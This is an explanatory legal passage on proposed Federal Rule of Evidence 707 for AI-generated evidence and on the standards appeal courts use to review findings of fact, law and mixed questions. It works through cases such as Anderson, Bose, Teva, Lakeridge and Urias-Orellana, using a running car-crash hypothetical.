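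Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers experts who use AI to reach an opinion, but the committee was concerned about AI output presented without an expert, for instance by someone who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system without knowing how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

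UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* sets out the June 2025 draft of the rule. Under the draft, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness, the court would have to find that the evidence met Rule 702's standards. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments. If the cyclist offered a program's estimate of the car's speed without calling an engineer, the judge would first have to find the program's method reliable.

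Many critics disliked the term "machine-generated". Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, would cover a computer printout, and warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to the worry that the rule would invite parties to do without experts by writing that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

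Others thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports the Justice Department's objections that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. One witness searched for cases in which a party offered conclusions from generative AI without an expert and found none, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026). But that search does not cover facial recognition, the committee's own example. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

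*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee accepted that lawyers cannot cross-examine a program, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine's output is reliable.

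Both drafts are about reliability, and neither has a counterpart to Rule 704(b). That rule restricts only "an expert witness", so it does not cover programs or ordinary witnesses. If an officer read out a program's conclusion that Diaz knew about the drugs, a judge might have to rely on other grounds, such as unfair prejudice, to exclude it. The revised draft does require that evidence help the jury, which would probably keep out a program's statement that a driver was negligent, as the same requirement does for human experts.

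Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's statement to prove that it is true. He would treat an AI system's statements as hearsay and have courts use the existing hearsay framework to decide which to admit. The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and an AI system cannot be cross-examined. Bellin's approach would at least cover the officer's ChatGPT answer, whether or not it counts as expert opinion.

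In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before putting the revised draft out for public comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the resulting symposium, planned for October, as a chance to consider whether the rule is needed at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

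## How appeal courts decide how far to defer

An appeal court reviews a question that a judge, jury or agency has already decided, so it needs a rule for how much weight to give that decision. Lawyers call this rule a standard of review, and it often settles the appeal. Gomez (2018) notes in *Vexed and Perplexed*, a guide for Colorado lawyers, that the side that lost at trial has a much better chance of winning when the appeal court owes the trial judge less deference, so lawyers consider the standard before they decide whether to appeal.

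### Five standards and one car crash

Under every standard, the reviewing court works mainly from a paper record, which contains a transcript of the testimony, the exhibits and any reasons the first decision-maker gave. Each standard requires the court to ask a different question about that record.

| Standard | Main use | What the court receives | What it asks | When it may overturn the decision |
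|---|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | Questions of law | The record and the judge's ruling | What is the right answer? | Whenever it disagrees |
| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | The record and the judge's written findings | Are we firmly convinced that this is a mistake? | Only if it is convinced |
| Abuse of discretion | Running the trial | The record and the judge's ruling | Was this one of the choices open to the judge? | If the choice was unreasonable or rested on a legal or clear factual error |
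| Substantial evidence | An agency's findings of fact | The agency's record and reasons | Could a reasonable person accept this evidence as enough? | If no reasonable person could |
| Any rational trier of fact | Criminal convictions | The record, read in the prosecution's favor, and the verdict | Could any rational fact-finder have been sure of guilt? | If none could |

Suppose a judge tries the cyclist's claim without a jury. The bystander says the car was going 50 and the driver says 35. An engineer estimates 45 from the skid marks, and the judge accepts that figure and holds the driver liable. Three appeal judges read the transcript and think the engineer underestimated how slippery the road was. They would have put the car's speed at about 38, a speed they consider reasonable on that bend.

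Rule 52(a)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids a federal appeal court to set aside a trial judge's finding of fact unless it is "clearly erroneous". The appeal judges merely disagree with a believable estimate, so the finding of 45 stands and the driver loses. If they could review the finding de novo, they would substitute 38 and the driver would win. If the trial judge had ruled that drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see, the appeal judges could replace that with the rule they thought correct, because it is a ruling on a question of law. Whether 45 was careless is a mixed question of law and fact. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 *Lakeridge* decision, the standard of review for a mixed question depends on whether answering it involves mainly legal or mainly factual work.

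The abuse of discretion standard applies to decisions such as whether to postpone the trial or admit a piece of evidence. One judge might let a second engineer testify and another might refuse because the testimony would repeat the first engineer's, and an appeal court could uphold both decisions. It would not uphold a refusal based on the mistaken belief that the law bars experts from estimating speed. As Gomez explains, a decision that depends on a mistaken view of the law is automatically an abuse of discretion, so an appeal court applying this standard often reviews part of the decision de novo.

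Suppose a licensing agency also holds a hearing, finds that the driver was doing 45 and suspends his license. The car's data recorder showed 36, but a technician testified that the recorder was faulty. A court might be firmly convinced that the recorder was right and still have to uphold the agency, because a reasonable person could have believed the technician. In principle, the court could more easily overturn the same finding by a trial judge. In practice the difference is small, because courts applying the clear-error standard also uphold plausible findings.

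### When a court may overturn a conviction

In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court reviewing the evidence for a conviction must ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Jackson had shot a woman, and a Virginia judge sitting without a jury convicted him of first-degree murder. He claimed self-defense and said he had been too drunk to premeditate a killing. Until then, when state prisoners complained of weak evidence, federal courts had generally asked only whether there was any evidence of guilt. The Supreme Court thought this too lax because a "mere modicum" of relevant evidence would satisfy it, while the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

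The court must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution. Where the evidence conflicts, it must presume that the fact-finder resolved the conflict in the prosecution's favor, even if nothing in the record shows this. The court may therefore be presuming findings that nobody made, as it may when a special verdict leaves out a question. Jackson lost under this test because a rational judge could infer that he was sober enough to intend Cole's death. He had fired several shots into the ground, reloaded, shot her twice at close range and then driven to North Carolina without mishap.

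Although the *Jackson* test is very deferential, an appeal court can overturn a conviction based on evidence that would support a civil judgment. Suppose the only evidence of speed is the engineer's opinion that the car was "probably" going 45. In the cyclist's lawsuit, the judge may rely on this opinion, and an appeal court reviewing for clear error would uphold the finding. If prosecutors charge the driver with an offense that requires a speed above 40, no rational jury could be sure of guilt from that opinion, so the appeal court would overturn a conviction. The appeal court defers to the fact-finder in both cases, but the jury in the criminal case had to be more certain than the judge in the lawsuit.

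Courts treat whether the evidence was sufficient as a question of law and review it de novo, which means they do not defer to the trial judge's opinion on it. They still defer heavily to the jury that weighed the evidence. A state prisoner can bring the same complaint to a federal court through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Coleman v. Johnson* (2012), the federal court must then defer both to the jury and to the state court that upheld the jury's verdict.

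### Four reasons to trust the trial judge

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading explanation of clear-error review in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants for the job of city recreation director in 1975. The four men on the hiring committee voted for a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education, and the one woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson. After a two-day trial, the judge found that Anderson was the better candidate and that the men had rejected her because of her sex.

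The appeal court read the same record and reversed. It thought the job was mainly about athletics, which made the young man's degree more relevant than Anderson's wider experience. Justice Byron White, writing for the Supreme Court, found both readings plausible. When the evidence permits two views, he wrote, "the factfinder's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous." The trial judge had chosen Anderson's reading, so the appeal court had to accept it.

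The dispute over one remark shows what a transcript can leave out. Anderson said the committee had asked whether her husband approved of her applying. Boone testified that the committee had not asked the men such questions, but also that she had told the successful candidate something like "and your new bride won't mind". The appeal court took this as proof that the committee had asked him a similar question. The trial judge, who had heard Boone describe the moment, thought she had been joking because she was annoyed at how the men had treated Anderson. White conceded that nobody could tell from the transcript which court was right, but Boone's tone of voice might have settled the question.

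The first reason for deferring is therefore that the trial judge sees and hears the witnesses. White added that trial judges get better at finding facts because they do it constantly. Repeating the work on appeal would use a lot of resources and, he thought, add very little accuracy. Finally, he thought the trial should be the main event, because the parties have already put their efforts into persuading one judge and making them persuade three more "is requiring too much".

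White acknowledged that even a judge who heard the witnesses often knows only which account is more likely, and that an appeal court knows less still. He did not claim that the trial judge was right. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but worried that overworked appeal courts would take the opinion as permission to stop reading records carefully. His worry is reasonable, because a court must read the whole record to tell whether a finding is plausible in light of it.

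### When the evidence is all documents or video

If the trial judge heard no live witnesses, the appeal court can examine everything the judge examined. Judge Jerome Frank concluded in a 1950 opinion that appeal courts could decide the facts afresh in such cases. *Review of Findings of Fact Based on Documentary Evidence* (Robins, 1985) described federal appeal courts as divided on the point. Some reviewed such findings afresh (de novo). The Fifth Circuit, in the South, kept the clear-error standard but deferred less when all the evidence was documentary.

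*Anderson* rejected Frank's theory because the text of *Rule 52* made no exception for documents. Justice Harry Blackmun declined to join that part of the opinion because the trial had included plenty of live testimony, so the Court did not need to decide the matter. An amendment that took effect that August settled the question, at least formally, by applying the clear-error standard to findings "whether based on oral or documentary evidence".

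The four reasons for deferring are not equally strong when a case is decided on paper. The trial judge no longer has the advantage of watching witnesses. That advantage was probably smaller than judges assumed, since experiments on lie detection have generally found that people are only slightly better than chance at judging honesty from a speaker's manner. The trial judge's experience still matters somewhat, particularly after months spent on a complicated case, but appeal judges are also practised at reading documents. Cost and finality remain as strong as before.

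White's claim that a second look adds little accuracy is most doubtful when there are no witnesses to hear. Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of interpreting a set of documents correctly and their errors are independent. A majority of three would be right about 78 percent of the time. Real judges read the same briefs and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true gain is smaller, but it may not be negligible. The committee that drafted the 1985 amendment argued instead that exceptions would weaken the legitimacy of trial courts, multiply appeals and move power between courts for no good reason. Those are reasons to leave a finding alone even if an appeal court could improve on it. They would apply equally to a trial judge's findings and to those of an AI system that had read only the documents, if a legal system chose to treat the AI's findings as final.

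Video is a harder case than documents because it feels conclusive. Appeal judges can watch a recording of the crash as easily as the trial judge did, but this does not make their interpretation of it any more reliable. The study of the *Scott v. Harris* chase described earlier found that viewers with different backgrounds disagreed about footage that eight justices had thought had only one reasonable interpretation. A recording is most useful for checking something specific, such as whether the brake lights came on before the car reached the bend.

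### When free speech is at stake

Appeal courts sometimes examine a finding of fact closely because they think a mistake would be too dangerous. The main American example began with a published review of a loudspeaker.

In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that musical instruments heard through the Bose 901 loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued. Arnold Seligson, the engineer who had supervised the listening test, testified for almost six days. He had heard the sound move only along the wall between the speakers, but he insisted that this was what "about the room" meant. The trial judge did not believe that an intelligent man could understand the phrase that way, and concluded that Seligson had known the sentence was false. A second judge set damages at about $115,000.

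Because the trial judge had classed Bose as a public figure, the First Amendment required the company to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and has little to do with spite. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Justice John Paul Stevens admitted that what a person knew at a given moment is a question of fact in the ordinary sense, but held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice.

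Stevens gave three reasons. The rule came from a common-law tradition that gave judges a large role, its meaning develops only as courts apply it to new cases, and the freedom it protects is too important to depend on one fact-finder. In a footnote he wrote that some largely factual questions matter so much for later cases and behavior that the fact-finder's answer should not be final. Lawyers sometimes call these questions "constitutional facts".

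Stevens accepted that Seligson's explanation was not credible, but disbelieving a witness does not prove the opposite of what the witness said. Seligson might have chosen a poor phrase in 1970 and been too stubborn to admit it at trial. If a wrong word and a bad excuse were enough, anyone who misused a word could be liable for knowingly publishing a falsehood.

Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that Seligson's state of mind was a question of pure historical fact. Appeal courts leave such questions to the fact-finder in criminal cases, where liberty is at stake and the burden of proof is even higher. He also argued that the demanding standard of proof already protected speakers from mistaken findings, and that appeal judges with only "bare records" were badly placed to decide whether a witness had lied. He thought independent review made more sense after a jury's general verdict,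 which does not state what facts the jury found, than after a trial judge had written out his findings.

Rehnquist has the better argument about knowledge, since no appeal judge had watched Seligson testify. Stevens's argument is about authority. It is strongest when local hostility might turn a jury against an unpopular newspaper, and there was little danger of that in a dispute over loudspeakers. His distinction between disbelieving Seligson and proving what Seligson had known would also have been a good reason to reverse under the ordinary standard, and he acknowledged that this "may well be" so.

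Gregory (1987), in *Whose Reasonable Doubt*, traces the *Jackson* test to the same principle that courts must review the facts on which a constitutional right depends. Yet courts read every conflict in the evidence in the prosecution's favor when they review a criminal defendant's case, and exercise their own judgment when they review a magazine's. This difference is hard to explain by the value of what each stands to lose.

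### Facts underneath a question of law

Appeal courts may also have to separate the legal and factual parts of a single ruling. Judges, not juries, interpret patents, and an appeal court treats the final interpretation as a question of law. But the judge may first have to settle a factual dispute about science.

*Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a patent on a method of making a drug for multiple sclerosis. The patent described an ingredient with a "molecular weight" of 5 to 9 kilodaltons, a unit of mass for large molecules. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was invalid because "molecular weight" could mean three different things. Justice Stephen Breyer illustrated this with ten molecules, of which four weigh 6 units, three weigh 8 and three weigh 9. The term could mean the most common weight,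 which is 6, the simple average, which is 7.5, or an average that gives heavier molecules more influence. Breyer put this last figure at more than 8, but the usual formula in chemistry gives about 7.7. His apparent error lends some support to his own view that appeal judges should be slow to overrule trial judges who have heard from the experts.

A graph in the patent seemed inconsistent with the first meaning, because a curve did not peak at the weight printed beside it. Teva's expert testified that converting the laboratory data into a curve would shift the peak slightly. Sandoz's expert denied this. The trial judge believed Teva's expert and upheld the patent. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, reviewed everything de novo and reached the opposite result.

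The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was wrong. Whether the peak would shift was a question of fact, so the appeal court had to accept the trial judge's answer unless it was clearly mistaken. The appeal court could still decide afresh what the patent meant in light of that answer, because that was a question of law. Breyer accepted that a finding of fact may come close to settling the legal question, but thought it was still a finding of fact. He compared it to a disputed confession, where appeal courts defer to the trial judge's finding on whether the police threatened the suspect, but not to the judge's conclusion that the confession was voluntary.

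Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the facts behind a patent's meaning should be treated as questions of law. He relied on earlier cases that treated a determination as more like law the more it defines rules for people outside the lawsuit. A patent binds every competitor, but two trial judges who believed different experts could give the same patent different meanings. Breyer expected this to happen only occasionally. His approach requires trial judges to write down the scientific finding separately from the interpretation, so that the appeal court can tell which part deserves deference.

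Courts draw a similar line when they review agencies. From 1984, a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises et al. v. Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce, et al* (2024). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court found that *Chevron* violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs review of federal agencies, and told judges to use their independent judgment about what statutes mean.

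Courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact after the decision. If a federal agency fined the driver's employer, a court would still ask only whether substantial evidence supported the finding that he was going 45. If the agency also claimed that his small van was a "commercial vehicle" under an ambiguous statute, its view might persuade the court but would no longer bind it. It therefore matters more than before whether a question is classed as fact or law, since an agency now has good reason to present its conclusions as findings of fact.

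### Why reversal rates are hard to read

If standards of review work as courts describe them, appeal courts should overturn legal rulings more often than findings of fact. Most observers think they do. Calleros wrote in *Title VII and Rule 52(a)* that appeal courts "seldom reverse" findings under the clear-error rule, and *Jackson* includes a reminder that courts do not often overturn convictions for lack of evidence. A group led by the law professor Peter Menell told the Supreme Court in *Teva* that the Federal Circuit, which then reviewed patent interpretations de novo, was overturning them at an unusually high rate.

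Reversal rates are poor measures of how much a standard of review matters, because the losing side chooses whether to appeal. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 findings of fact and 1,000 legal rulings, the appeal court would overturn 20 findings and 200 rulings if every loser appealed. But appeals are expensive, and lawyers know the standards, so losers challenge only 80 findings and 800 rulings, including all those the court would overturn. The court then reverses a quarter of the challenged decisions in each group. The published rates are identical, even though a legal ruling was ten times as likely to be overturned.

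Settlements distort the figures further, since parties who can predict the result have little reason to wait for it. Gomez observes that lawyers seeking reversal present a dispute as legal, while those defending the judgment call it factual. Courts sometimes recite both standards without making clear which they applied to each part of the case. A judge who already wants to reverse could therefore call the question legal, and the choice of standard would then partly result from the decision instead of causing it.

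Comparing appeals before and after a change in the rules gives better evidence than comparing different kinds of question. Researchers could compare similar patent disputes from before and after *Teva*, including those that nobody appealed. Even then, a fall in reversals would show only that appeal courts had become more deferential. It wouldn't show that trial judges had become more accurate, because a court that upholds the finding of 45 miles an hour decides only that the trial judge was entitled to make it.

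## Mixed questions: deciding whether the facts meet the legal standard

An appeal court that accepts the finding that the driver was going 45 miles an hour must still deal with the trial judge's conclusion that this was careless. The parties agree on what the driver did and what care the law requires, but they dispute whether his driving met that standard. Courts have struggled for decades to say who should decide this.

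### A definition in a footnote

The usual definition of a mixed question comes from a footnote in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which Black workers at an Alabama railcar factory challenged its seniority system as discriminatory. A question is mixed when the facts are settled, nobody disputes the rule, and the issue is "whether the facts satisfy the statutory standard" (quoted in Warner, 2005, *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions*). The Court held that whether the people behind the seniority system had meant to discriminate was a pure question of fact rather than a mixed one, so the appeal court should not have replaced the trial judge's answer with its own.

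In the same footnote the Court admitted that it had sometimes deferred to trial judges on mixed questions and sometimes decided them afresh. Newman (2026), in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, finds four approaches in the case law. Some courts always review de novo, some always review for clear error, some apply separate standards to the factual and legal parts, and some choose a standard by asking which part predominates. Newman, a federal appeal judge, thinks the word "mixed" is misleading, because law and fact do not blend the way gin and vermouth do in a martini. A judge can state each separately and then apply the law to the facts. But separating them doesn't settle who should make the final decision on whether the facts meet the legal standard.

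### A $2.76 million claim for $5,000

The leading modern case began with the bankruptcy of a company called Lakeridge, which owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and another $2.76 million to its sole owner, MBP. In 2011 Lakeridge proposed a reorganization plan that would have reduced both creditors' rights, and U.S. Bank refused. A bankruptcy court can impose such a plan on an unwilling creditor, but only if another affected class of creditors agrees. The consent of an "insider" does not count. The statute's list of insiders includes anyone in control of the company, so MBP's consent could not meet this requirement.

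MBP therefore needed someone else to own its claim. Kathleen Bartlett, an MBP board member and Lakeridge officer, offered it to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000, less than 0.2% of its face value. Rabkin bought the claim and consented to the plan. U.S. Bank objected that he was an insider too, because he and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship. The bankruptcy judge found that the couple lived apart and managed their money separately, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment. The judge concluded that Rabkin was not an insider.

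In *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court separated three questions the bankruptcy judge had to answer.

| Kind of question | In *Lakeridge* | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What makes someone an insider if the statute does not list him? | De novo |
| Fact | Did Rabkin and Bartlett share a home or pay each other's bills? Why did he buy the claim? | Clear error |
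| Mixed | Do those facts show a sale at arm's length? | The parties disagreed |

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, said that how an appeal court should review a mixed question depends on "whether answering it entails primarily legal or factual work". Some mixed questions require judges to turn a broad standard into more detailed principles that other courts can use, and appeal courts should usually decide those afresh. Appeal courts should usually defer to the lower court when the question requires a judge to weigh evidence, decide whom to believe and deal with facts that, in the words of an earlier case, "utterly resist generalization".

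Kagan then reasoned that, under the appeal court's legal test, whether Rabkin was an insider depended on whether he had bought the claim at arm's length. By the standard definition, that meant whether he and the seller had dealt with each other as strangers would. Kagan called this "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". She also found that answering it would require little development of the law, because judges had long applied the idea of an arm's-length deal without needing to elaborate on it. Another opinion on Rabkin's $5,000 purchase would give other courts very little guidance, so the appeal court had been right to review only for clear error.

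The classification is reasonable, although the question is less factual than it sounds. Nobody could have observed whether Rabkin acted "as if" he were a stranger. A judge has to imagine how a stranger would have behaved and compare that with what Rabkin did. But the Court is right that this comparison depends heavily on the details of one sale.

Under *Lakeridge*, appeal courts can still correct a bankruptcy judge who misunderstands what "arm's length" means, and they can refine the idea if judges begin to apply it in incompatible ways.

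### When the legal test may be wrong

Kagan took the appeals court's legal test as given, because the Supreme Court had declined to consider whether it was correct. Under that test, someone the statute does not list is an insider only if he is as close to the company as the listed insiders and the deal was not at arm's length. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the decision but doubted the test.

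A company director who strikes a fair bargain is still an insider, and his consent still does not count. Sotomayor could not see why a fair bargain should keep someone equally close to the company from being an insider too. She suggested two other tests. A court could compare Rabkin with the people on the statutory list, such as the relatives of an officer, or it could treat the terms of the sale as one piece of evidence about the whole relationship. Either test might require more legal work and therefore a different standard of review.

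She also thought Rabkin might have lost under either. Bartlett had offered the claim to nobody else, there was no evidence that anyone had negotiated the price, and it was unclear what MBP had gained apart from a friendly vote. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that the failure to look for other buyers could itself be a strong sign that the sale was not at arm's length.

The concurring justices had found a weakness in the Court's method, because the legal test determines what the mixed question is and therefore how much legal work is needed to answer it. If a court adopts a narrow test whose last step sounds factual, it leaves the decision to the trial judge, perhaps without intending to, whereas a vaguer test would leave more of the decision to the appeal court.

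Morrison (2018), in *U.S. Bank National Ass'n v. Village at Lakeridge*, finds the justices' unease somewhat reassuring. Critics, including Morrison, sometimes suspect the Court of choosing a standard of review to reach the result it wants. In this case, several justices plainly disliked the result but still voted for the standard that preserved it.

### Police searches and copied code

The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about police searches. In *Ornelas v. United States* (1996), officers in Milwaukee noticed a loose panel inside a car, removed it and found two kilograms of cocaine. The search was lawful only if they had probable cause, meaning that what they knew would lead a reasonably prudent person to expect to find contraband or evidence of a crime. The Court held that appeal judges should defer to the trial judge's findings about what the officers saw, but should decide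 for themselves whether those facts amounted to probable cause.

Whether police had probable cause depends on the details of each encounter at least as much as whether a sale was at arm's length depends on the details of the sale. Warner points out that the Court itself called probable cause a "commonsense" and "nontechnical" idea, which makes it sound like a question for a jury. The Court chose de novo review mainly to "unify precedent", so that a constitutional right would not depend on which trial judge heard the case. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, replied that these cases vary so much that one decision rarely helps with the next.

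Scalia's argument fits the *Lakeridge* test better than the majority's does. Kagan dealt with the conflict in a footnote by treating constitutional questions as an exception. Appeal courts often review those questions de novo even if this means "plunging into a factual record", as they did in the dispute over the Bose loudspeaker.

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, so that programmers could use familiar commands when they wrote software for Android phones. A jury decided that this was fair use, a defense to copyright infringement. The appeal court decided the issue afresh and ruled for Oracle.

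The Supreme Court restored Google's victory after deciding the fair use question itself instead of deferring to the jury's conclusion. It held that judges must accept a jury's findings on matters such as how much of a work the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed the market for it. But judges have the final say on whether those facts amount to fair use, because that is mainly legal work. The jury had answered only whether Google's use was fair, without separate findings on the underlying facts, so the courts had to assume that it had resolved the factual disputes in Google's favor.

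### Immigrants and veterans

In immigration cases, whether a mixed question is labeled legal or factual can determine whether a court may review the decision. Congress has barred courts from reviewing certain deportation orders except on "constitutional claims or questions of law". In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men with drug convictions missed a deadline for asking to reopen their cases, and immigration officials refused to excuse the delay because they found that the men had not been diligent enough. The Supreme Court held that applying a legal standard such as diligence to undisputed facts counts as a "question of law" under this statute, so a court could hear the men's challenge.

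The Court extended this rule to hardship decisions in *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024). An immigration judge had decided that deporting a man to Trinidad and Tobago would not cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his American son, who had severe asthma. The Court held that a mixed question remains a question of law for this purpose even if answering it requires close attention to the facts.

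Newman thinks this statement casts doubt on *Lakeridge*, and he reads *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) as a rejection of it. *Bufkin* concerned disability benefits for veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt if the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin's doctors had disagreed about whether he had post-traumatic stress disorder. The Court ruled 7–2 that deciding whether evidence is roughly balanced is mostly factual, so the special court for veterans' appeals should review that decision only for clear error.

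The conflict Newman sees is probably only verbal. The issue in *Wilkinson* was whether a court could review the decision at all, while *Bufkin* and *Lakeridge* were about how much a reviewing court should defer. In *Wilkinson*, the Court said that a fact-heavy question calls for more deference. A court can therefore review a mixed question as a question of law and still defer to the original decision because the answer depends heavily on the facts.

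The U.S. Supreme Court explained this distinction in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times, but men kept finding him. They demanded money and threatened to leave him like his half-brothers, and one assaulted him. To qualify for asylum, he had to show past persecution or a well-founded fear of future persecution.

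The immigration judge believed the applicant but denied him asylum. Under the regional appeal court's precedents, death threats amount to past persecution only if they are "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", and he had offered no medical or psychological evidence of that. The judge also thought the applicant could live safely outside his hometown.

Appeal courts disagreed about how to review such decisions. According to Valdez's *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access* (2026), six decided afresh whether undisputed facts amounted to persecution, and five deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court unanimously required deference under the substantial-evidence standard, which courts already applied to the agency's findings of fact.

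Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson acknowledged that persecution is a mixed question, although the statute requires deference only to "findings of fact". She relied mainly on history. In a 1992 asylum case, the Court had deferred to the agency's whole decision, including its application of the legal standard, and in 1996 Congress wrote language very similar to the Court's into the statute. Jackson also argued that asylum decisions depend mostly on facts, since even a judge who ends up believing the applicant must assess whether the applicant is telling the truth. This second argument is weak in Urias-Orellana's case. The immigration judge believed him, and watching him testify was little help in deciding how menacing a death threat must be to count as persecution.

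Valdez writes that the Court found the question strictly factual, but Jackson's opinion does not say that. Her objection to the use of the 1992 case is stronger. She argues that the case concerned why guerrillas had threatened a man, a question of fact about their motives, and not whether their threats were serious enough to be persecution.

As in *Lakeridge*, the justices did not examine the legal test. Urias-Orellana had not challenged the rule about menacing threats, and the government agreed that if someone did challenge it, courts would decide afresh what "persecution" means. A future applicant might therefore do better to challenge the rule than its application to the facts. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the decision as a forerunner of three rulings at the end of the same term that gave the executive branch extraordinary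 deference on immigration enforcement.

### Why negligence usually goes to the jury

Deciding whether a driver was negligent is much like deciding whether a police officer had probable cause. Both mean judging someone's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done or believed. Warner calls such judgments "evaluative determinations" and finds no analytical difference between these two. Yet juries usually decide negligence, and appeal courts seldom overturn their decisions.

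Judges once hoped to turn negligence into a set of rules. Before he became a judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested that a judge could instruct the jury on what the law required under every version of the facts it might find. The law professor Francis Bohlen answered in 1924 that nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances.

Holmes tried the idea as a Supreme Court justice in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train had killed a driver at a crossing where he could not see far along the track, and Holmes wrote that a driver in that position must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless or dangerous, because a train can arrive while the driver is walking back to his car. The Court limited Holmes's rule and let a jury decide.

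Searches vary as much as car crashes do, so variety alone cannot explain why courts treat negligence differently from probable cause. Newman suggests, as an idea for further research, that courts care more about giving clear guidance to the police than to everyone who might injure someone. This is plausible, partly because legislatures already give drivers much of the guidance they need through speed limits and traffic signals, while officers deciding whether to search a car depend heavily on judges' rulings.

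Another reason is that ordinary people are supposed to set the standard. Warner observes that even a perfect lie detector would not replace the jury, because jurors would still have to decide whether the conduct it revealed was reasonable. That judgment is also hard to separate from the facts it is based on. People who see a car take a bend too fast tend to think "that's dangerous" without first estimating its speed, and they may remember the judgment longer than the details.

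When a judge tries a negligence case alone, the argument for deference based on ordinary people's standards no longer applies, because one trial judge represents the community no better than three appeal judges do. Morrison notes that negligence suits against the federal government have no jury, and that the *Lakeridge* test could sensibly apply to them. It would lead to clear-error review in some but not all of them. The case for deference would then depend on how much the trial judge had learned from hearing the evidence, and on cost and finality.

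Courts can also divide the work between judge and jury. In a lawsuit for malicious prosecution, the jury decides what the person who brought the charges knew and did, and the judge decides whether that amounted to probable cause. Courts could split negligence the same way, but they have decided that they want the jury's judgment on careless conduct and not on probable cause.

### Warner's test: can a court refine the rule?

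In *All Mixed Up About Statutes*, Warner (2022), by then a trial judge in Arizona, proposed a more practical way to sort some mixed questions. Under his test, if a court can refine the rule further in a way that would apply to other cases, doing so is a question of law. If the rule is already as clear as it can reasonably be, and the only issue is whether it covers these facts, the fact-finder should decide. He would leave evaluative judgments such as negligence to the fact-finder unless there is a policy reason not to, so his test is mainly for statutory terms with a definition to apply.

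His examples come mostly from state courts.

| Question | What the court did |
|---|---|
| Is a dog rescue an "agricultural use" of land? | Ruled that it is, which settles the matter for dog rescues generally |
| Does a "crosswalk" include the ramp leading to it? | Ruled that it does not |
| Was a BB gun a "deadly weapon"? | Left it to the jury, because the answer depends on how the person used the gun |
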